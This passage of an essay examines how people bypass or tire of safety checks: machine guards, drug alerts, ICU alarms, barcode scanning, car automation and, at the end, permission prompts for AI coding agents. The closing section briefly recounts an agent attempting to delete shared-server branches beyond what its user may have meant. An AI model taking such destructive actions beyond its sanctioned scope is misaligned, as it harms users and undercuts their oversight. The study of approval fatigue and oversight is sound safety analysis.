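On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the bypass at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues took the experts' rating as roughly correct and attributed the operators' lower rating to their long experience of nothing going wrong. That fits Rasmussen's account of how work drifts towards the limit of safe operation, but the experts' ratings were also opinions. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, not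 all of them caused by the bypass. Without figures for similar machines with working guards, it is impossible to say how many accidents the bypasses added.

### A second survey, fifteen years later

The insurers repeated the exercise online between 2020 and 2022, this time in all industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024) reports answers from 839 people, mostly safety specialists, recruited through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media. People who choose to respond may well have seen more bypassing than most. On average, the respondents estimated that people bypass guards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass is permanent.

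The fall from 37% to 27% is hard to interpret because the first survey asked about guards and the second about machines, and a machine counts as bypassed if even one of its guards is. If every machine had three guards, and people had bypassed 37% of all guards at random, about 75% of machines would have had at least one bypassed guard. Either bypassing has fallen a great deal since 2004, or the estimates are very rough. Most respondents (57%) did think bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had increased.

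The reasons had changed little. When asked which tasks most often led people to bypass guards, 63% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52% set-up and 51% repairs. Forty-five percent said people often or constantly bypassed movable guards, such as doors with interlocks. Only 15% said the same of devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls, which get in the way less.

About half of the respondents knew of at least one bypass that a supervisor had been aware of. Respondents in those firms estimated that people had bypassed guards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% in firms where supervisors did not tolerate it. They also reported more accidents caused by a bypass (36.8% of respondents against 17.9%). Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy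 to use and hard to defeat. Tolerant supervisors probably do encourage bypassing, but the link could also arise because the more bypassed machines a firm has, the more likely it is that a supervisor has noticed one and that someone has been hurt.

### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have better records than factories because the computer that gives a warning can also record the response. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it for problems such as an overdose, an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and shows an alert if it finds one. The doctor can then change the prescription or override the alert.

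Heleen van der Sijs was in charge of introducing a computerised order entry system at a Rotterdam hospital when doctors complained to her about useless alerts. They admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them, as van der Sijs (2009) recounts in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. To find out how widespread this was, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 publications for *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In the nine that gave figures, doctors had overridden between 49 and 96% of alerts.

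The rate does not seem to have fallen since. A more recent hospital study, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations. It cites other recent studies with rates of 91, 94 and 96%.

High override rates may not be due to carelessness. Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 1% are hazardous, and the software flags 95% of the hazardous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Doctors would then be right to override 990 of its 1,085 alerts.

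| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Alert appears | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| No alert | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alerts are correct, so a doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 990, or 91%. False alerts outnumber true ones because safe prescriptions are much more common than hazardous ones. The same arithmetic applies to any check for rare events, including permission prompts for an AI agent's actions.

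The override rate also cannot distinguish the perfect doctor from a careless one. The perfect doctor stops all 95 hazardous prescriptions that the software caught. A second doctor who also overrides 91% of the alerts, but chooses them at random, stops about eight and lets the other 87 through.

Some experts have proposed that doctors should override no more than 40% of alerts, but van der Sijs and colleagues found no explanation for this limit. In this example, a doctor with perfect judgement could meet the limit only if the software flagged at most about 63 of the 9,900 safe prescriptions, instead of 990. Otherwise the doctor would have to change safe prescriptions to meet it.

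### Whether doctors override the right alerts

The important measure is therefore how many true alerts doctors override. Some evidence suggests that they distinguish between more and less serious alerts. At a Birmingham teaching hospital included in the review, doctors overrode 53% of the less serious overdose alerts but only 27% of the serious ones. The difference was much smaller for alerts about drug combinations, where they overrode 93% of the less serious alerts and 85% of the serious ones.

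Other studies in the review are less reassuring. In a survey of British general practitioners, 22% admitted overriding alerts about drug combinations without checking them. At a Boston hospital, the override rate for alerts about definite allergies rose from about half to almost three-quarters over five years. The rate alone doesn't show whether doctors there had stopped paying attention or had learned which alerts were useless.

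In two of the studies, reviewers checked whether the alerts were correct and found that 36.5% and 39% were false. In primary care in Boston, the reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of correct alerts. At a teaching hospital in New York, doctors overrode 48% of the correct alerts. These findings can both be right, because a correct alert does not always mean that the prescription should change. For example, a patient may need two drugs that interact, and the doctor may already be monitoring the effects. The New York figure includes both justified overrides and mistakes. The Boston reviewers tried to separate the two, although they may have missed the same problems as the doctors they were judging.

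Doctors in the review mostly said that they overrode alerts because the alerts were not serious, did not apply to the patient, or kept reappearing. Some also said that the treatment was too important to change, that they trusted their own knowledge, that the patient did not want a different drug, or that they had no time. These reasons are self-reported, and it is easier to tell a researcher that an alert was irrelevant than to admit to not reading it.

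Asking doctors for a reason when they override an alert does not reliably show whether the override was justified. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study by Grizzle and colleagues in which more than 70% of the overrides concerned critical drug combinations, and 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. A missing justification may mean that the doctor had no good reason or that typing one took too long.

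Even an alert that doctors nearly always override may be useful to some of them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists whether their hospital could safely switch off its most frequently overridden alerts. Switching them off throughout the hospital proved problematic. Doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs, so a surgeon might need an alert that a heart specialist did not, and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

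### Alarms in intensive care

Drug alerts appear when a doctor is prescribing, but the monitors beside intensive-care beds can sound at any time. In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue.

To find out how many alarms nurses are exposed to, Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm for all 461 patients in the five adult intensive-care units of a San Francisco hospital over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

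Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded heart traces and other signals, and judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. Pairs of the researchers agreed on 95% of a test sample.

| Alarm | What the monitor reported | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm, no effective heartbeat | 158 | 32% |
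| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Slower run of beats from the lower chambers | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Very slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient, whose heartbeat produced an unusually weak signal in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were also false. The 88.8% figure applies only to these six kinds of alarm, not to all 2.5 million alarms.

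Many of the true alarms were also of little use. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 episodes were all life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A nurse who had learned to discount this alarm would have been right almost every time but would have made a serious mistake in those 12 episodes.

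The hospital and its staff caused some of the noise. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment, so the manufacturer had set its alarm to appear as a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 audible and silent alarms an hour for six days. The patient's heart rate hovered around the alarm limit of 130, and nobody raised the limit. Staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and without that setting the monitor can misclassify a paced beat as a dangerous rhythm.

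Newer papers often give even higher rates of false alarms, but many of these figures come from earlier studies. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* quotes a range of 86 to 99.5%, and *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* quotes 72 to 99%. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* gives 85 to 99%, but includes alarms that were correct and clinically insignificant. Alarm counts also depend on the method. In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014) recorded alarms in person in a Brazilian coronary unit and counted 426 in 40 hours. Almost half came from equipment other than monitors, such as pumps and ventilators. Drew and colleagues did not count alarms from such equipment.

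None of these counts measures alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues recorded what the monitors did, not how nurses responded. A nurse who responds slowly to an alarm that is false 95% of the time may be making a reasonable choice about which patient needs her most. Fatigue would mean that she also becomes slower to respond to reliable alarms. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to compare how nurses exposed to different numbers of false alarms respond to the same true alarm. The Therac-25 operators who kept pressing the key to proceed could have been fatigued, or they could have been making a reasonable choice about which warnings to act on.

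### Workarounds to barcode scanning

Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent nurses from giving a patient the wrong drug. The nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer warns her if they do not match the doctor's order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses used these systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of possible failures, and examined a month of computer records from four of the hospitals.

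A study of barcode systems for giving medicines in hospitals found 15 kinds of workaround. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on a doorframe, on a belt ring or around their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the patients' wristbands. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in the dose, or carried medicines for several patients at once. Some muted the alarms to avoid waking patients. Where the computer cart was too big for the patient's room, nurses left it in the corridor, where they could not see its warnings.

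Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes.

| Source of the problem | Causes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | Flat batteries; lost connections; similar beeps for a good scan and a wrong one |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods; someone has thrown the packet away |
| Organisation | 12 | Medicines without a readable barcode; the pharmacy sends the wrong tablet size; too few staff |
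| Patient | 2 | The wristband is under sterile drapes; the patient is asleep or agitated |
| Surroundings | 3 | Noise; a medicine kept in a distant refrigerator; no wireless signal |

Some causes came from attempts to make the system work. Staff who had found batteries flat kept them charging constantly, which made the batteries fail sooner. Labels reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode on some medicines.

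These nurses had much the same reasons as the German machine operators. The safeguard slowed them down or did not fit the job. Most of the causes were beyond a nurse's control, so Koppel and colleagues doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help much. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, still lists unreadable barcodes, poor connections and interruptions among the obstacles.

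The computer records showed that nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient checks. "Override" is broader here than in the studies of drug alerts. It covers every case in which a nurse recorded giving a medicine without a confirming scan, whether or not the computer had given a warning. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medicine overrides, the only recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan. A nurse in that position has no warning to ignore and may have to choose between giving the medicine unscanned and delaying the treatment.

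The records also miss some of the most dangerous workarounds. When a nurse scans a copy of a patient's barcode on the doorframe, the computer registers a correct scan, even if she is standing beside someone else. A hospital that judged nurses by their override rates would count her as fully compliant and treat a colleague who reported a torn wristband as a problem.

The system was still useful. Over a later 12 months, nurses at the four hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 warnings of a wrong drug or patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many errors the workarounds caused, so their study cannot show how much the workarounds reduced this benefit. The nurses they watched also knew they were being observed, and probably followed the rules more closely than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted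 medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016 to avoid this problem.

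## Experiments and road statistics on how people behave when protected

A hospital's records can show that a nurse skipped a scan, but not how carefully she would have checked the medicine if the hospital had no scanners. Researchers have compared people with and without a safeguard mostly on roads and in laboratories. They were testing two claims that are easy to confuse, that protected people take more risk, as Perrow believed of truck drivers with better brakes and captains with radar, and that people watch less closely when automation does part of the job. A driver chooses to speed up because he trusts his brakes, but he may not notice his attention wandering while the car steers itself.

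### Peltzman's reasoning and Wilde's stronger claim

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that these features would save as many lives as engineers expected.

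In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) reasoned that drivers weigh the time saved by driving fast against the higher risk of a crash. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who then has a reason to accept a slightly higher chance of crashing in return for a quicker journey. Peltzman judged the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking" since regulation began, and concluded that extra deaths among people outside cars had offset the benefit to those inside.

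Other researchers disputed the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of the behaviour Peltzman described, but the engineering benefits of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

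Peltzman's reasoning predicts only the direction of the change. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which each person adjusts their behaviour to keep risk at a target level, as a thermostat does with temperature. If he is right, a safety device has no lasting effect unless it changes how much risk people are willing to accept. The idea goes back to experiments in the early 1960s that measured drivers' anxiety by how much they sweated. According to Delta, a publication of Delft University of Technology, drivers in these experiments adjusted their speed to keep the apparent risk steady. However, a driver's anxiety may be a poor guide to his chance of being killed.

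### How much extra risk cancels a safeguard

A driver's chance of dying in a crash is the chance of having one multiplied by the chance that it is fatal. Suppose a device cuts the chance that a crash is fatal by 40%. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, cite a survey of laboratory evidence that put the benefit of front-seat belts at 40 to 50%. If drivers become careless and have 10% more crashes, their deaths still fall by 34%, because 1.10 × 0.60 = 0.66. Crashes would have to rise by 67% to cancel the benefit, because 1 ÷ 0.60 is 1.67.

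The belt does not protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so they get no benefit to offset the harm from additional crashes. In the years Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 people a year died in cars on American roads and about 5,000 died outside them. The table shows how the device would change those totals, assuming that nobody had it before and that the extra crashes are as severe as the others.

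| | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the device | 35,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| With it, same number of crashes | 21,000 | 5,000 | 26,000 |
| With it, 10% more crashes | 23,100 | 5,500 | 28,600 |
| With it, 54% more crashes | 32,300 | 7,700 | 40,000 |
| With it, 67% more crashes | 35,000 | 8,300 | 43,300 |

The device stops reducing total road deaths once crashes rise by about 54%. If drivers compensated until their own risk returned to its original level, as Wilde's theory implies, more people would die on the roads than before.

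### Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They are a good test of compensation because drivers can feel them working. They performed well on test tracks, and one study predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's theory on taxi drivers in Munich. They assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment matters because people who choose to buy safer cars may already be more careful. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how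 much the brakes protected them in certain conditions.

The two groups of taxis crashed at about the same rate but had different kinds of crash. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, explains that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall. Although the similar crash rates seem to support Wilde, drivers who were holding their risk of harm constant would have had enough of the lighter crashes to bring total harm back up.

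A change in the kinds of crash does not prove that drivers have changed their behaviour. Evans, a researcher at General Motors, compared the 1991 versions of seven of the company's models, which had no anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them as standard. On wet roads, the newer cars were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver behind, even if its own driver behaves as before.

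Evans also found that rollovers rose by about 39% relative to other crashes, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. This could be because drivers went faster, or because cars leave the road differently when the driver can still steer. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found that women and older men had more accidents in cars with anti-lock brakes. One explanation it considered was that younger men are physically better able to use the brakes.

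Other results Evans collected are mixed. One study based on police reports found 6 to 8% fewer crashes, and an American insurance study found no change. In Canada, insurers received 9% fewer claims but the average claim was 10% more severe, so the total cost barely changed (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00). The benefit on real roads was therefore smaller than the tests had suggested, but these studies cannot show how much of the shortfall came from drivers taking more risk.

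### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a much larger test. New York made belts compulsory in December 1984, and by the end of 1995 every other state except New Hampshire had passed a similar law. Because the dates differed, Cohen and Einav could use data from 1983 to 1997 to compare states that already had a law with states that did not. They looked separately at deaths among people outside cars, because seat belts can affect those only by changing how people drive.

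In a simple comparison, states where more people wore seat belts had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars. This may be because people are more likely to wear a belt where driving is dangerous, though some earlier researchers had taken such a pattern as support for Peltzman. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use was associated with fewer deaths in cars. They then used only the part of the increase in belt use that the laws had produced, arguing that the date of a law depends mostly on politics. The estimated benefit to occupants was then larger, and belt use had no significant effect on deaths outside cars.

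Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the government had expected 5,536. They attribute the gap to the government's method rather than to careless driving. The government estimated belt use from drivers involved in fatal crashes instead of from roadside counts.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these findings, extended the data to 2019 and used newer statistical methods. Laws that let the police stop a driver for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths in cars. Weaker laws, which let the police fine only drivers they have stopped for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Most estimates again showed no clear change in deaths outside cars.

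Some calculations did show an increase, however. In one of Cohen and Einav's, states that started with the stricter kind of law had about 8% more deaths outside cars. They called this a puzzle, since it disappeared when they measured deaths differently. Anderson and colleagues found the same increase in the early data but not over the longer period. When they gave more populous states more weight, states that had tightened a weak law showed a significant increase in three of four calculations. With so many calculations, a few such results could arise by chance, but they could also reflect a small amount of compensation.

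The seat-belt evidence counts much more strongly against Wilde's claim than against Peltzman's reasoning. If drivers had kept their own risk of death at a fixed target, deaths in cars would not have fallen when more people wore belts. Peltzman's reasoning requires only some extra risk-taking, and an increase of 2 or 3% in deaths outside cars would be hard to detect because the numbers are small and vary a good deal from year to year. It is also unclear why drivers would adjust by exactly enough to cancel the benefit, especially as few could say what their risk of death is.

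A defender of Wilde could reply that the target applies to a person's risk per year, not per mile, and that people with safer cars drive more. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because whenever deaths per mile fall, the defender can suggest that people are taking the risk in longer journeys or some other activity instead.

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019), a review of 23 studies, gives even less support for compensation. Eighteen of the studies found no sign that people wearing helmets took more risk, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported the idea. In many of the other studies, cyclists with helmets rode more safely, although this may only mean that cautious people wear helmets. Together with the road data, the review suggests that compensation is usually partial or too small to detect.

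### Why the size of the effect depends on what people can gain

*Notes on risk compensation* cites apparently strong evidence that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, take much more risk when they are better protected. It suggests that much of the contrast with ordinary roads is explained by how much drivers can gain from going faster. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while an ordinary driver who goes faster because he is wearing a belt may save a few minutes.

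The argument comes from a simple model of one AI developer with no competitors. Other people do S amount of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable to make its system, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with more safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and a good outcome at C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the system. It therefore maximises (C + k)e^(−C/S) by choosing C = S − k, provided this is above zero.

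If k is zero, the developer always sets C equal to S, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work people do. If k is 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%.

These results assume that the developer can keep gaining from more capability without limit. If C cannot go above 1, the same doubling of safety work raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%, because the developer cannot trade the extra safety for more capability. Air travel has followed both patterns. The first aeroplanes were so dangerous that hardly anyone flew, and making them safer led to more crashes because many more people flew. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, since an airline gains little from flying recklessly.

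This also limits what traffic statistics can show about a control room. A driver wearing a seat belt also chooses the speed, and usually gains little by going faster. In a plant, a manager may set the pace, operators and neighbours bear much of the danger, and extra output may be worth a great deal. So even if motorists compensate only slightly for added protection, a company could still compensate a lot, like the managers in Sagan's example who run a plant harder after fitting a second safety device. Even then, the operators themselves will not necessarily take more risk if they have no share in the extra profit.

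### A model of competing AI developers

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in an August 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which several competing developers each trade safety against performance. A developer that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, as long as it avoids a disaster. In this scenario, researchers then discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer, and every developer learns of it.

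If the developers kept performance the same, the discovery would make their systems safer. But each can instead use it to build a more capable system at the old level of risk, and any developer that doesn't will fall behind rivals that do. In the model, this can cancel out the discovery's entire safety benefit.

The outcome depends on how close developers already are to the highest performance they can achieve. Developers who care little about safety may already be at that limit. If so, they cannot use the discovery to go further, and it reduces the danger. Developers who have been holding back for safety can use it to increase performance. Under these assumptions, a small safety discovery may, oddly, do the most good among the least careful companies.

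A discovery can raise the total risk only if it works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit on performance, which would allow some compensation even among developers already at the limit.

Models that make other assumptions about competition support the same conclusion but add little evidence. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that developers divide their spending between safety, which lowers the chance of disaster, and performance, which helps them compete. They calculate the best strategies numerically for chosen input values. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race for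 ever if the risk of disaster is low and do not race if it is high. *Information in risky technology races*, which presents a related model, advises readers not to rely heavily on any single model, including its own.

The assumption that caution puts a company at a disadvantage is reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. It is less certain that developers respond to a lower risk by taking more of it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people's choices in a simulated race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress but built up risk for the player who made them. Players' unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own willingness to take risks. If real companies behave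 like these players, they might offset less of the benefit of a safety discovery than Trager's model predicts, though a company that is behind would still take unsafe shortcuts. A simulated race is very different from a real company's decisions, but nobody has yet measured how AI companies change their plans after a safety discovery.

### What automation leaves people to do

The claim that people watch less when automation helps them does not depend on their trading safety for speed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator must do the rest, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

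People are poor at both tasks. Research on vigilance has found that even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Taking over from automatic controls is difficult because skills fade without practice. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand also knows what it has been doing and is likely to do next, while one who has only been watching needs time to work this out. Automatic controls can make matters worse by compensating for a growing fault, which hides it until they can no longer compensate. By then the plant is already behaving strangely, so an operator who has had less practice needs more skill than usual to take over.

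Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to step in. This is a problem for a company that bought the automation to save on skilled staff. She also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant often learned the job by running it manually. Their successors will not have that experience, so a plant may work well for years before anyone notices the loss of skill.

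### An experiment on reliable and unreliable automation

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested part of this argument in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Forty volunteers used a simple computer flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the volunteers were supposed to catch.

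For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The volunteers whose system alternated caught 82% of the faults that it missed, compared with 33% for those whose system was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The amount of other work also mattered. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. People with several tasks gave less attention to the one that seemed not to need it, so complacency in this experiment was not simply boredom. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed later studies, found the same effect in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

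Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a fault does not prove that someone was complacent. A person with three tasks cannot look at everything, and may be right to look least often at the gauges that a machine is already monitoring. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often a sensible person would check the gauges, then show that the volunteers checked less often. Much the same difficulty arises with the nurse who responds slowly to an unreliable alarm. Designers still have to deal with the missed fault, whether or not the person was complacent.

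The volunteers differed only in the automation they were given, so the experiment is good evidence about cause, but it is poor evidence of how often operators in a real control room would miss a fault. The volunteers' automation failed every few minutes, whereas good industrial automation may run for months without a serious failure, which should make it harder to monitor. But control-room operators also have training, colleagues, separate alarms and a strong interest in avoiding an accident. A half-hour laboratory session cannot show the combined effect of these influences over a career.

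### Drivers who learn to satisfy the reminder

The problem also occurs on real roads, in cars with partial automation. These cars steer within the lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash had a similar task.

Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, filmed 20 volunteers who each drove a borrowed car for four weeks. Ten had a Volvo with a system that steered and controlled the speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. They had also become far more likely to take both hands off the wheel with the system on than when driving manually.

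Manufacturers try to prevent such lapses with reminders. A car may show a message if it detects no hands on the wheel, then sound a warning, and finally slow down or switch off the automation. In 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the same institute published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers received 3,858 warnings over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, most often by nudging the steering wheel.

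The reminders appeared to work increasingly well in the car's own records, because after the first week far fewer of them progressed to a stronger warning. But film from inside the cars showed that as drivers learned the pattern of the reminders, they became more likely to look away from the road, do something else or have both hands off the wheel in the seconds around each one. They had learned how to satisfy the system, which measured pressure on the wheel, not whether they were watching the road.

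Both studies were small, and the volunteers knew they were being filmed, which probably made them behave better than usual. Neither study can show how many crashes the inattention causes. It is also unclear which of the two claims they support. A driver who picks up his phone because the car is steering may have decided the risk is worth taking, or may have slipped into the habit without thinking about risk. The remedy depends on which it is, since telling drivers about the danger might change a decision but would do little to change a habit. In either case, a manufacturer that counted only the reminders that drivers answered would conclude that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

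## Data on how people approve the actions of AI agents

Software developers can click "approve" without checking what they are approving, much as drivers learned to satisfy a car's reminders without watching the road. Many developers now use coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out a request such as "fix this bug" by reading the project's files, editing the code, running the program and trying again if something fails. Agents do much of this work through shell commands, which are typed instructions that the computer carries out at once. These commands range from harmless ones, such as listing the files in a folder, to destructive ones, such as deleting all of those files.

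A permission prompt stops an agent before an action, shows the person what the agent is about to do, and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally showed a prompt before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Checking the finished code cannot replace these prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, or a file read can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code.

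An approval prompt offers no protection unless the user reads it. It looks much the same whether the command is harmless or ruinous, and sometimes only the user can tell which it is. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent tried to delete the branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. The command would look ordinary to anyone who did not know what he meant.

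### What the usage figures can show

In that March 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which it blamed on approval fatigue, the counterpart of alarm fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, for the same reason that a high override rate for drug alerts did not. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have improved and the count no longer includes people who have switched the prompts off.

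The August post also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans in which Claude Code described what it intended to do before starting, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users are evidently willing to refuse, but a plan gives them much more to disagree with. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because she sees a danger, so the gap does not show how many commands she should have refused.

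Users' settings are better evidence because people change them deliberately. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code with the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

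These users have bypassed the safeguard much as machine operators do, and for similar reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who use AI agents in software work. One complained that approval prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" and people who never see a prompt. Some developers run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and turning the prompts off there may be sensible. Anthropic's figures do not separate these cases.

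### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out whether people notice a command they should refuse. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs, and it blocked 937 of them (89%).

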